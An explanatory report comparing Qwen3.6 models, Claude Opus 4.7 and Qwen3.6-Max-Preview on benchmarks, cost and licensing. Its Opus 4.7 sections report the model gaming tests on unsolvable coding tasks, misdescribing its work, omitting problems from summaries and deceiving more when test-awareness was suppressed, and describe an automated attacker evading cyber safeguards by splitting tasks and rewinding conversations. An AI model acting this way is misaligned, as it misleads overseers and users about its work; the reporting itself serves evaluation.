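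Six days later Willison tried the 16.8 GB version of Qwen3.6-27B. It took just under three minutes to draw a pelican that he called outstanding for a model of that size, and he liked this one better than the Opus drawing too. A Hacker News reader thought it was so good that the task must have been in the training data. Willison also asked for an opossum on an electric scooter, and in his caption he described the result as a grey, cat-like creature on a motorcycle. The model may have been trained more on pelicans, but two drawings are far too few to establish this.

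The result also depends partly on chance. Another user on Hacker News ran the same version of the 35B-A3B model on an older laptop, an M1 Max with 64 GB, and got a noticeably different pelican in under 90 seconds.

Willison wrote that he very much doubted that a 21 GB version of Qwen was more powerful or useful than Anthropic's latest model. The test began as a joke about how hard it is to compare models, but for a long time the models that drew better pelicans also tended to be more useful. He thought this result had broken that connection. His trials show that a model on a laptop could produce a working drawing of a kind that the best models had managed only recently. They don't test whether it can find a bug in a large program or keep working for an hour.

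### Independent tests

Artificial Analysis combines the results of nine tests in an index of general ability. Its *Qwen3.6 27B vs Claude Sonnet 4.6* gives Qwen3.6-27B 38 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is cheaper than Anthropic's Opus models, 48. Migdał quotes slightly different figures from the same firm, 37 for the 27B model and 32 for the 35B-A3B model, and notes that 37 is about the level of GPT-5 in mid-2025. By that measure, a model that can run on a good laptop was less than a year behind the best hosted ones. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, reports that the 27B model's successor, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 52 in August.

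The most careful direct comparison of the two models is a cybersecurity study, *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026). In each task, the model received the source code of a program with a known security flaw and a description of the flaw. It had to create a file that crashed the flawed program but not the repaired one. Both models ran at full precision on the same 96 GB graphics card and in the same harness. Each model got three attempts per task, on ten tasks, with up to two hours per attempt.

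Each model succeeded in 21 of its 30 attempts, and in four of 12 on the four hardest tasks. On those hard tasks, the median attempt lasted about ten minutes for the mixture-of-experts model and 75 minutes for the dense model. The dense model ran out of time in five of the 12 attempts, so it might have solved more with a longer limit. It used 32 million tokens per success, compared with 67 million for the mixture-of-experts model. The small number of attempts could hide a real difference in ability, but the result doesn't support the idea that the dense model is clearly better at every kind of programming work.

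The same experiment supports Alibaba's claim that the new generation was better than the last. The Qwen3.5 models of the same two sizes each succeeded in only one of the 12 hard attempts. García-Carrasco and colleagues also tested quantized versions of Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8, but not of Qwen3.6. The quantized versions had at most one fewer total success than the full-precision versions, and some scored higher.

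One run by Qwen3.6-27B shows that a model can diagnose a flaw correctly and still fail to exploit it. The task was to crash an image program with a damaged file, and the model identified the faulty function and the missing check within six messages. It then submitted 27 files that failed to crash the program. Each began with the byte that marks a PNG image, but the program required the byte for a related format and rejected the files before reaching the flaw. The model noticed the wrong byte only when it inspected its own file on the 28th attempt.

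Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, was slightly less accurate on general knowledge than the older, dense Qwen3.5-27B, but almost twice as fast. *JET* (2026), a study of how models score answers, tested both on 14,042 multiple-choice questions using an RTX 4090. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B answered 82.6% correctly at 4.2 questions per second, while Qwen3.5-27B answered 85.1% correctly at 2.2 per second.

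The largest gap between Alibaba's figures and someone else's was on Terminal-Bench 2.0. *QLORA SFT Distillation Effects on Qwen3.6 27B Agentic Coding Harness Fluency* (2026) tested Qwen3.6-27B on all 89 tasks in three harnesses. The model solved 38 tasks (42.7%) in Pi, 31 (34.8%) in OpenAI's Codex and 22 (24.7%) in OpenHands, while Alibaba reported 59.3% using the Terminus-2 harness. Each score comes from a single run, and the Codex run included retries after technical faults. The Pi and Codex runs used a 4-bit model, and replies in Pi were limited to 8,192 tokens, about a tenth of Alibaba's limit. These conditions are harsher than Alibaba's but closer to what a person with one graphics card would use. Compression alone can't explain the low scores, since the OpenHands run used the most precise weights of the three and scored lowest.

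### Where the models fail on long tasks

Ellis does most of his work with Claude or OpenAI's Codex, and says he would never leave the 27B model to work alone on a long task. He once asked it to suggest new commands for one of his company's programs. It made some reasonable suggestions, then repeated the same five for half an hour while the graphics card drew 600 watts. Another time he asked it to add an output option to a set of commands. The model handled the first one or two convincingly and wrote tests, but couldn't work out how to suppress a warning. Ellis told it to write a small helper program instead. It got the indentation wrong, damaged the file while trying to repair it and carried on without asking for help.

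Ellis thinks heavy quantization makes such loops more likely. However, his company runs an 8-bit version with the context at full precision, so the loops aren't limited to heavily compressed versions. He had also changed some of Alibaba's recommended settings to try to stop the loops, and those changes may have had effects of their own. An earlier local Qwen model, compressed to 4 bits, had failed differently. Told to explore a computer "from every angle", it read file after file until its context was full and then began to invent file names. It wrote a clear report when Ellis asked for only a quick look.

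The local model still helped Ellis recover enough money to pay for its card. He wouldn't send customers' data to an outside service, so he had the model analyse licence records, and it found that one customer had been underpaying by a factor of four to five for more than a year. The task suited the model because it was limited in scope and a person checked the result.

Other experienced users divide their work in a similar way. Georgi Gerganov, who created llama.cpp, calls Qwen3.6-27B a very capable model for programming but uses it for "small mundane tasks", according to TraeAI's *A quote from Georgi Gerganov*. Migdał prefers the dense 27B model to the faster mixture-of-experts model because he would rather have a third as much code of higher quality. When he asked both for a hexagonal version of Minesweeper, the 27B model set up the project as instructed, while the faster model ignored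 the instruction and put everything into a single file.

There are also reports of success on longer work. In *Qwen 3.6 35B A3B did the agentic spec workflow 13 models couldn't*, a developer describes how the mixture-of-experts model made dozens of tool calls, produced 174 software requirements and stopped when it had finished. Earlier local models had failed at this kind of job, which had led him to conclude that dense models were better at using tools. He developed the software that ran the test, and the number of requirements is weak evidence of their quality. But his experience suggests that the mixture-of-experts design itself isn't what makes local models fail on long tasks.

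### What the Apache 2.0 licence permits

The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use the two models for any purpose, including commercial products, without paying Alibaba. People may copy the weights, change them and pass on or sell the result, and they don't have to publish their changes. Anyone who distributes the model must include the licence, keep the existing copyright notices and mark the files they have changed. The licence also covers any Alibaba patents that the released model necessarily uses, but a user who sues claiming that the model infringes a patent loses that protection. It gives no right to use Alibaba's trademarks and comes with no guarantee that the model works.

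Other companies can therefore compete with Alibaba in selling access to these models. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.6 35B A3B* lists four companies that host the 27B model and eight that host the 35B-A3B model. Alibaba charges $0.60 per million input tokens for the 27B model and $0.38 for the 35B-A3B model. This price difference is much smaller than the ninefold difference in computation. NVIDIA also distributes the 35B-A3B model, under its own agreement that refers to the Apache licence, according to NVIDIA's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B* (2026).

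Developers have also used the right to change the weights. *Qwopus-3.6-27B-Coder* is the dense model trained further for programming. With reasoning switched off and its weights compressed to about 5 bits each, it solved 335 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and wrote about 100 tokens per second on an RTX 5090. Dense models are easier to train further than mixture-of-experts models. *What Broke & Why* warns that further training can disrupt a mixture-of-experts model's router, making it send too many tokens to the same few experts, and that a common method of reinforcement learning breaks down on such models.

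The licence covers the weights that Alibaba released. It doesn't require the company to publish its training data, which people would need to rebuild the models from scratch, or to release later models on the same terms. But Alibaba can't withdraw the permission from people who keep to the conditions, and a downloaded copy keeps working whatever the company decides. Ellis and Migdał both give this as a reason to run models locally, and both cite the sudden withdrawal of Anthropic's hosted model Claude Fable 5 as an example of the risk.

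## Claude Opus 4.7: Anthropic's strongest generally available model

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026. At the time, it was the company's most capable model available to the general public. Nine days earlier, Anthropic had announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, but offered it only to selected organisations because hackers could do so much damage with it. Customers can use Opus 4.7 only through Anthropic's own services or the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

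### What changed from Opus 4.6

Anthropic presented Opus 4.7 mainly as better at programming, with the largest gains on the hardest tasks. Early users told the company they could hand over work to the model that had previously needed close supervision. Anthropic also says the model devises ways to check its work before reporting back, such as testing a bug fix.

Opus 4.7 follows instructions more literally than earlier models, which sometimes interpreted them loosely or skipped parts. This can cause trouble for customers with prompts written for those models. If a company's prompt limits every answer to under 100 words, Opus 4.6 might have exceeded the limit when a user asked for a detailed explanation, while Opus 4.7 is more likely to stay within it. Anthropic advised customers to revise their prompts and harnesses.

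The model accepts images of up to 2,576 pixels on the longer side, or about 3.75 megapixels, which is more than three times as many pixels as earlier Claude models accepted. This helps agents that operate a computer from screenshots, because small text can become unreadable when software shrinks an image. Anthropic says Opus 4.7 makes better use of notes it has saved in files, so it needs less explanation when it starts a new task in a long project.

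Users can choose how much the model reasons before it answers. TheRouter, a site that documents models, lists five effort levels: low, medium, high, xhigh ("extra high") and max. Xhigh is new. More effort generally gives better results on hard problems but takes longer and uses more tokens. Anthropic made xhigh the default in Claude Code but left the default at high for developers who connect their own software.

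Anthropic also launched a test version of task budgets, which let developers guide how many tokens the model uses over a long job. In Claude Code, it gave Max plan subscribers access to auto mode, which lets Claude make permission decisions itself instead of asking the user.

### Coding scores

Opus 4.7 scored higher than Opus 4.6 on all three main programming tests. The last column shows the gain in tasks, assuming Anthropic used the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro.

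| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 53.4% | 64.3% | About 80 of 731 tasks |
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.8% | 87.6% | 34 of 500 tasks |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 65.4% | 69.4% | Three or four of 89 tasks |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Opus 4.8, repeats the first two scores for Opus 4.7. The other figures come from TheRouter, which attributes them to Anthropic. The Terminal-Bench figure is supported by OpenAI's comparison, which puts Opus 4.7 about 13 points below GPT-5.5's 82.7%.

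The 11-point gain on SWE-bench Pro is the best evidence of progress. Many of the test's tasks are broken, but both Claude models were given the same ones, and the gain is large. The gain also moved Anthropic from behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which scored 57.7%, to well ahead of it. The gain on Terminal-Bench is small enough to be partly due to chance.

The score on SWE-bench Verified is harder to interpret. OpenAI's reviewers had found serious faults in about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, but Opus 4.7 failed only about 62, so it must have passed at least about 20 of the faulty ones. Some of these have tests that reject correct solutions. Opus 4.7 may have guessed what the tests required or seen the answers in training. Anthropic screens its results for memorised answers, but the screening may miss some.

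FrontierSWE, an outside test, gives some support to the claim about long jobs. It has 17 very large engineering problems, such as speeding up a compiler, and allows each model 20 hours per problem. By the time Anthropic released Opus 4.8 in late May, Opus 4.7 ranked third, with an average rank of 4.15, and Opus 4.6 ranked fourth, with 4.94. Opus 4.8 ranked first. It also scored 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, and at its lowest effort level it matched Opus 4.7's best result at any level.

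Opus 4.7 was worse than its predecessor at finding several items in a long text, as allthings.how's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* points out. On one such test, with 128,000 to 256,000 tokens of context, the score fell from 91.9% to 59.2%. This weakness makes the model's window of 1 million tokens less useful, because the model may miss information it needs in the text.

The decline didn't extend to every long-context task. In GraphWalks, the model has to trace links through a network of randomly named points that fills the context. Anthropic reports that at 256,000 tokens, Opus 4.7 scored 76.9% on the harder version, up from 61.1% for Opus 4.6, and 93.6% on the easier one, down slightly from 95.4%. Customers who rely on long documents would have to test the new model on their own work.

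### Why the same price could mean a higher bill

Anthropic charges the same price per token for Opus 4.7 as for Opus 4.6, but it changed the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Anthropic said that the same text would produce 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens, depending on its content. The model also reasons more at the higher effort levels, especially late in a long job, and Anthropic bills this reasoning as output.

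At $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, a programming job in which Opus 4.6 reads 400,000 tokens over many steps and writes 20,000 costs $2.00 for input and $0.50 for output, or $2.50 in total. If Opus 4.7's tokenizer produces 1.35 times as many tokens for the same text, the job uses 540,000 input tokens ($2.70) and 27,000 output tokens (about $0.68), for a total of $3.38. If longer reasoning then increases the output by half, to 40,500 tokens, the total rises to $3.71, 48% more than on Opus 4.6.

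The token count for some text rose by more than Anthropic's upper figure. Willison ran the same prompt through both tokenizers and got 5,039 tokens for Opus 4.6 and 7,335 for Opus 4.7, 1.46 times as many. He expected the new model to cost around 40% more. OpenRouter's *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer* found that token counts rose 32–45% in its customers' traffic. That comparison covers real work rather than a single prompt, but it doesn't use identical text.

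Caching reduces the extra cost, because Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal price for cached text. If nine-tenths of the input in the example came from the cache, the new tokenizer would add about 31 cents to the job instead of 88, excluding any charge for storing the text. The percentage increase would be the same, since the number of cached tokens grows too.

Opus 4.7 could still be cheaper per finished job if it needs fewer attempts. Anthropic reports that it used tokens more efficiently than Opus 4.6 at every effort level on an internal programming test. In that test the model worked alone from one prompt, and Anthropic warned that the result might not apply when a person keeps adding requests.

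Many users saw the change as a hidden price rise. Jellyfish Research's *The Opus 4.7 Tokenizer Tax*, an analysis of about 17,000 Claude Code users, described a consensus that Anthropic had raised the price by as much as 40% without changing the list price. Anthropic had disclosed the tokenizer change and its likely effect in the launch announcement, but customers who looked only at the price list would have missed the increase.

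### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model whose skill at hacking comes from its ability to program and reason. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how it found thousands of serious security flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

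The model could also turn flaws into attacks. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of the machine. It did nearly all of this work without human guidance. Anthropic reported these flaws to the software's maintainers, who fixed them before Anthropic published the details.

Anthropic wrote in the Mythos Preview system card that it had withheld the model from general release because of this large increase in ability. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to let defenders use the model first. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use. After that, the model would cost participants $25 per million input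 tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.7.

Partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May, according to the first update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic added that checking and repairing flaws had become the slow part of the work. This limits what defenders gain from early access, because attackers can still exploit a flaw until it is fixed. Anthropic announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would join (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

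### Cyber safeguards in Opus 4.7

Anthropic wanted to release models as capable as Mythos Preview more widely, but first it needed a reliable way to block dangerous requests. It chose to test new safeguards on a weaker model, Opus 4.7, which was the first to have them. While training Opus 4.7, Anthropic also experimented with ways to reduce the model's hacking ability without reducing its other abilities.

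The results of those experiments are hard to judge. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by the blogger thezvi, summarises the scores in the model's system card. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known security flaws, Opus 4.7 scored 73%, Opus 4.6 74% and Mythos Preview 83%. Given how much Opus 4.7 had improved at programming in general, the flat score might mean that the training had some effect. However, in a test of attacks on the Firefox browser, partial successes rose from 22.8% of attempts for Opus 4.6 to 45.2% for Opus 4.7. Full successes remained rare at 1.2%, compared with 72% for Mythos Preview. To measure the effect of the training, Anthropic would have to compare Opus 4.7 with a version trained without it.

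The safeguards watch for three kinds of request:

- **Prohibited uses**, which almost never have a legitimate purpose. Anthropic blocks these by default.
- **High-risk dual uses**, which could do serious damage but also have legitimate purposes. Anthropic blocks these by default too.
- **Other dual uses**, which are less dangerous and often legitimate. Anthropic allows them.

Security professionals can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program to have blocks lifted for work such as testing a client's network for weaknesses.

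A determined attacker could still get past the safeguards. Anthropic (2026) later built an automated attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 without safety training. The attacker tried to get other models to complete realistic hacking tasks, with up to 400 turns per attempt. It could split a task into harmless-looking steps, and rewind or restart the conversation when the safeguards blocked it. It completed most of the tasks with Opus 4.6, which had no blocking safeguards, and with Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which did. It completed 5% with Claude Fable 5, a later public model that had much stricter safeguards. Some of the tasks were simple or had legitimate uses, so completing them didn't always mean serious harm, but the first version of the safeguards didn't stop this kind of attack. Anthropic had released that version partly to learn from its use.

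A reader of thezvi's post objected to Anthropic's justification for the release, arguing that if the company keeps comparing new public models with a stronger model it has withheld, each one will look safe while public models get steadily closer to the withheld one. The objection has limited force for Opus 4.7, because its hacking scores were mostly close to those of Opus 4.6, which was already on sale, but it applies more to later releases.

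### Alignment findings

In its alignment assessment, which examines whether a model behaves as its developers intend, Anthropic called Opus 4.7 "largely well-aligned and trustworthy, though not fully ideal in its behavior". The model rarely deceived users, flattered them or helped with misuse. It was more honest than Opus 4.6 and took fewer reckless or destructive actions when something blocked its work, though Mythos Preview did better on both counts. Opus 4.7 refused 0.28% of harmless requests, down from 0.71% for Opus 4.6.

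Opus 4.7 resisted prompt injection well. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or file that an agent reads. Anthropic and the security company Gray Swan later held a week-long contest in which experts attacked several models without knowing which was which. About 0.4% of attacks on Opus 4.7 succeeded, compared with 1.6% for GPT-5.5, the lowest rate among other companies' models. An agent that reads thousands of pages is still at some risk, since an attacker can try many times.

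The model was more easily persuaded by a plausible explanation for a request. In one test, a user began by asking for help with a dating profile and then tried to get a false identity for a romance scam. Opus 4.7 helped with the profile and refused the rest, even after the user rephrased the request three times. In another test, a user presented questions about violent extremism as creative writing. Opus 4.7 pointed out where the conversation was heading but kept writing scenes that showed how recruiters work on people's emotions. Anthropic attributes both results to how heavily the model weighs the user's framing of the latest message.

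It also cheated on programming tasks that had no honest solution. Without a warning, it did so in 45% of cases, for example by writing code that passed the tests without doing the job. Explicitly telling it not to cheat reduced the rate. thezvi lists other failures that had become less common but still occurred, such as claiming access the model didn't have and misdescribing what it had done. When Anthropic later asked models to summarise flawed programming sessions, Opus 4.7 left out the important problems several times more often than Opus 4.8, which did so 3.7% of the time.

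Some of the good results may depend on the model recognising that it is being tested. Anthropic gave it a simulated task with time pressure, nobody to ask and a chance to do something destructive. In about 9% of the transcripts, Opus 4.7 remarked that it might be in a test, compared with about 1% for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. It usually noticed because the simulated tools gave inconsistent results, so the higher rate doesn't prove that it would recognise a more realistic test.

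Anthropic then suppressed the patterns inside the model associated with recognising a test. The model became more deceptive, by a slightly larger margin than earlier models had. It invented data and claimed to be human, and in one case it inserted a fake security flaw into a program after failing to find a real one. Such behaviour was still rare. thezvi concludes that Opus 4.7 holds back partly because it doesn't want to get caught. That is possible, but changing a model's internal workings can also disturb behaviour unrelated to tests. The experiment is a good reason to distrust very low deception rates, but it doesn't show how often the model deceives people in ordinary use.

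A mistake in training adds to the uncertainty. In 7.8% of training episodes, the reward system had access to the model's written reasoning, which Anthropic had meant to keep out of the grading. A model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to hide what it is doing, which would make its reasoning less useful for monitoring. The same mistake had affected Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

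Anthropic had Mythos Preview review the assessment, apparently with access to internal discussions. The review described the assessment as fair but a little mild in places. Such a review is a useful check on whether Anthropic left out something it knew, but it can't reveal problems that Anthropic's researchers never found.

The system card also covers model welfare, the question of whether a model has interests that people should respect. Opus 4.7 described its circumstances positively. *Opus 4.7 Part 3* argues that the model had probably learned to give approved answers, which would make them poor evidence about its welfare. Anthropic also expressed doubts about the answers.

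### Early users' experiences

Anthropic's launch page quotes strong praise from early testers, but companies choose which testers to quote. thezvi thought the system card's results suggested a solid improvement for programming and everyday use, but not a fundamentally different kind of model. He found people's experiences varied more than with earlier Claude models. He advised treating Opus 4.7 like a colleague, because it gave worse results to users who barked orders at it, and reconsidering old standing instructions, which might no longer help.

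Some early complaints had simpler causes. Bugs affected the model in its first days, and thezvi suggested that people who had run into them try again. He also criticised the confusing "adaptive thinking" setting, which lets the model decide how much to reason. Users who switched it off, perhaps expecting a fixed amount of reasoning every time, got none at all. In Claude Code, the new xhigh default used up subscribers' token allowances faster, so he advised people close to their limits to choose a lower level.

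## Qwen3.6-Max-Preview: the claim to first place on six coding benchmarks

Four days after Anthropic released Opus 4.7, Alibaba released an early preview of its next flagship model. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-Max-Preview* says the model is still under active development and promises further gains in later versions. From 20 April people could chat with it on Qwen Studio, Alibaba's chat site. The date when developers could connect their own software is less clear, because Alibaba described this access as "coming soon" in one place and as available in another. OpenRouter listed the model on 27 April.

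OpenRouter's *Qwen3.6 Max Preview* gives a context window of 262,000 tokens. The exact figure is 262,144 (256 × 1,024), which explains why DataNorth AI wrote 256,000. Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, Alibaba's most capable model, could take in only about a quarter as much text as Qwen3.6-Plus.

### Gains over Qwen3.6-Plus

Alibaba reports its largest gain on SkillsBench, 9.9 points, which is about eight tasks if it again used 78 of the benchmark's tasks. The score rose by 6.3 points on SciCode, which tests code for scientific problems, and by 5.0 on NL2Repo, in which the model builds a whole repository from a written description. It rose by 3.8 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, or three or four of the 89 tasks, so luck could explain much of that gain.

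The gains outside programming were mostly smaller. The model improved by 2.3 points on SuperGPQA, a test of specialist knowledge, and by 5.3 on QwenChineseBench. It also gained 2.8 points on ToolcallFormatIFBench, which checks whether a model writes tool requests in the required format. This matters for agents because the harness may be unable to carry out a badly formatted request.

Alibaba's post now gives Max-Preview's SciCode gain over Qwen3.6-Plus as 6.3 points, which is the better figure to use. Some reports give 10.8, including Build Fast with AI's *Qwen3.6-Max-Preview* (2026) and Zhitong Finance's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.6-Max preview version* (2026). The Zhitong Finance report repeats Alibaba's announcement almost word for word on the day of the release, and all its other figures match the post. Alibaba may have corrected the number after publication, but it hasn't explained the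 difference. If it did correct it, either Max-Preview's score went down or Qwen3.6-Plus's went up. If Max-Preview's score went down, any lead over other companies' models on SciCode would have shrunk too.

### Which rivals Alibaba included

Alibaba claimed the top score on six programming benchmarks: SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0, SkillsBench, QwenClawBench, QwenWebBench and SciCode. NL2Repo is missing from the list despite the five-point gain, presumably because at least one rival scored higher.

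The claim depends on which rivals Alibaba tested. Alibaba published the scores as a chart and described the other models in its text only as "leading frontier models". Hacker News readers discussing the chart mentioned Claude Opus 4.5 and GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and one found it odd that the chart had no OpenAI model. Build Fast with AI also took the Claude scores to be mostly those of Opus 4.5. *Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max-Preview Challenges GPT-5.4 on Agentic Coding* (Rowe, 2026) names Opus 4.6 instead. The confusion may come from Terminal-Bench, where Anthropic's own score for Opus 4.6 happens to equal Alibaba's score for Max-Preview.

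Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K2.6 on the same day as Max-Preview. A reader quoted in Hacker News' *Qwen3.6-Max-Preview* compared the two announcements and found that Kimi scored slightly higher on both tests they shared. The table adds the scores Anthropic and OpenAI had published for their models.

| Model | Released in 2026 | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
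| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 20 April | 57.3% | 65.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | 58.6% | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 64.3% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March | 57.7% | 75.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | 53.4% | 65.4% |

On these figures, Max-Preview comes fourth of five on SWE-bench Pro and ties for last on Terminal-Bench. Build Fast with AI gives it 58.4% on SWE-bench Pro, which would put it third, still about six points behind Opus 4.7.

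Most complaints on Hacker News were that Alibaba had compared Max-Preview with Opus 4.5, when Opus 4.6 had been available for ten weeks. But against Opus 4.6, Max-Preview would still have led on SWE-bench Pro and tied on Terminal-Bench. The absence of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 matters much more. GPT-5.4 leads Max-Preview by only about three tasks out of 731 on SWE-bench Pro, but by about nine out of 89 on Terminal-Bench.

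### The case for Alibaba's comparison

Alibaba had at most four days to test Opus 4.7. If it used the same Terminal-Bench setup as for its other models, with five runs of 89 tasks and a limit of three hours per task, it needed 445 attempts per model on that test alone. The short time is a good reason for leaving out Opus 4.7 and an even better one for leaving out Kimi K2.6, but a poor one for leaving out GPT-5.4, which had been available for more than six weeks.

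Alibaba could also object that the scores in the table come from different harnesses. If it again ran all the models on its corrected version of SWE-bench Pro, its chart is a fairer comparison in that respect than a table of four companies' figures. Opus 4.7 leads by seven points, or about 51 of the 731 public tasks. Max-Preview would be level only if differences in harness and tasks accounted for that whole gap. That is possible, but the corrections could also have raised Opus 4.7's score, since some of the faulty tests reject correct work.

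The evidence from Terminal-Bench is weaker. Opus 4.7's lead is only three or four tasks, and the same model's results can vary much more than that between harnesses. Even GPT-5.4's lead of nearly ten points could come partly from OpenAI's test conditions.

Alibaba's own comparisons didn't always use the same conditions, either. Build Fast with AI reports that Max-Preview beat Opus 4.5 by 10.3 points on SkillsBench. If Alibaba took the Opus score from the official leaderboard, as it did for Qwen3.6-Plus, the two scores come from different sets of tasks.

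Some Hacker News readers defended Opus 4.5 as the right model to compare against. One said it was the first model good enough to save him time on a wide range of programming work, so many people would want a model of similar quality at a tenth of the price. Max-Preview's list price turned out to be about a quarter of Opus 4.7's for input and a third for output. The comparison with Opus 4.5 is still useful to someone looking for a cheaper substitute, but it supports Alibaba's claim to first place on six benchmarks only among the models in the chart.

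### The two tests Alibaba made itself

Two of the six first places are on Alibaba's own tests, QwenClawBench and QwenWebBench. A company can learn a lot from a private test, especially about the kinds of work its customers do. But it also chooses the tasks and the scoring, and can adjust its training until the score rises, while outsiders can't rerun the test without the tasks.

In QwenWebBench, another AI model judges the web pages and games that the tested model makes, and the score is a rating instead of a percentage. Build Fast with AI reports ratings of 1,558 for Max-Preview and 1,182 for Opus 4.5, and calls this Max-Preview's most convincing win. If the ratings work like Elo ratings in chess, a 376-point gap means the judge would choose Max-Preview's work over Opus 4.5's about 90% of the time.

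However, Alibaba Cloud gives Opus 4.5 a rating of 1,536 in its table for Qwen3.6-27B, published two days later. With that rating, Max-Preview leads by only 22 points and would win about 53% of the time, which is a near tie rather than a decisive win. The two ratings for Opus 4.5 can't both be right unless Alibaba recalculated the scale in between. Alibaba's own table is the better source, and Build Fast with AI may have copied another model's number from the chart.

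On Alibaba's own test, the rating of one of its smaller models, 35B-A3B, rose from 978 in the Qwen3.5 generation to 1,397 in Qwen3.6, according to Unsloth's copy of Alibaba's figures. Google's similar-sized Gemma 4 model has 1,178, so Alibaba went from 200 points behind it to 219 ahead. Alibaba may have made its models much better at building web pages, or it may have trained them to produce what the judge prefers. Independent tests of the same kind of work would help to distinguish between these explanations.

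### Independent results

Rowe reports that Artificial Analysis gave Max-Preview 52 points on its index of general ability. Zhitong Finance wrote that this made it the highest-ranked Chinese model, ahead of GLM-5.1 and MiniMax-M2.7, but didn't mention Kimi K2.6. The 52 points may not be comparable with the 38 that Qwen3.6-27B has on the firm's site, since Artificial Analysis revises its index. On BenchLM, another combined ranking, GPT-5.4 led Max-Preview 89 to 81.

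A page that draws on OpenRouter's listing has more detailed results from Artificial Analysis:

| Test | What it covers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | Conversations in which the model acts as an agent | 95.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 88.8% |
| IFBench | Following instructions | 76.6% |
| LCR | Reasoning over long texts | 69.7% |
| SciCode | Code for scientific problems | 46.9% |
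| Terminal-Bench Hard | Difficult command-line tasks | 43.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard questions from many fields | 28.9% |

The score on Terminal-Bench Hard doesn't contradict Alibaba's 65.4%, because its tasks are harder. The model did well on science questions and on conversations in which it acts as an agent, but was much less reliable at difficult programming. The claim to six first places can't be checked against these results, because SciCode is the only one of the six tests that Artificial Analysis ran in the same form, and the page gives no rivals' scores for it.

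Users' reports were mixed. One Hacker News user found Max-Preview far weaker than GPT-5.4 Pro, a more expensive OpenAI model. He said Max-Preview spent perhaps 15 seconds on a problem that would have taken GPT-5.4 Pro 15 minutes. Another user, who was developing a path tracer (a program that simulates light to produce realistic images), said Qwen had given him correct mathematical advice when Claude and Gemini had misled him. A third found Qwen better than Opus at writing single functions but worse at completing a whole programming job. The last two didn't say which Qwen model they had used, so their comments are weak evidence about Max-Preview.

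### The mistaken parameter count

Alibaba hasn't published the size of Max-Preview. Some pages, including DataNorth AI's, mistakenly give it the parameter counts of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (35 billion total, 3 billion active), the downloadable model Alibaba had released four days earlier. CnTechPost's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.6-Max preview with stronger instruction-following capabilities* (2026) distinguishes the two models but covers both in one short article, so a hasty reader could easily attach the numbers to the wrong one.

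The scores also show that Max-Preview and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B are different models. Max-Preview scores about eight points higher on SWE-bench Pro and 14 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

OpenRouter's listing describes Max-Preview as a mixture-of-experts model with about 1 trillion parameters, which would make it more than twice as large as the biggest Qwen3.5 model with open weights. The listing gives no source for the number, and Alibaba hasn't confirmed it. The number of active parameters is unknown, so even a correct total wouldn't be enough to work out how much computation the model needs per token.

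### Price and retirement

Max-Preview cost $1.30 per million input tokens and $7.80 per million output tokens, 2.6 times the regular price of Qwen3.6-Plus. OpenRouter offered it at a 20% discount, for $1.04 and $6.24. Kimi K2.6 cost less, at $0.95 and $4, and had slightly higher published scores on the two tests that appeared in both announcements.

Long jobs could cost more than a programmer would expect from the list price. One Hacker News user pointed out that Alibaba's cache keeps text for only a few minutes and reuses it only if a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one. If a programmer stops to read the model's changes before replying, the stored text may expire, and the programmer pays full price for the whole conversation on the next request. He gave no measurements, so it is unclear how often this happened.

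A copy of OpenRouter's page for Qwen3.6-Max-Preview shows use of 22 billion tokens a week, far less than the 1.4 trillion that the free version of Qwen3.6-Plus had handled in a day. The figure dates from soon after the listing, when OpenRouter didn't yet have enough data for a daily chart.

Alibaba Cloud's *Model decommissioning policy* divides models into stable and preview versions and recommends the stable ones for software that customers rely on. OpenRouter scheduled Max-Preview's retirement for 9 October 2026, less than six months after its release, and advised users to move to a September version of Qwen3.8-Max.

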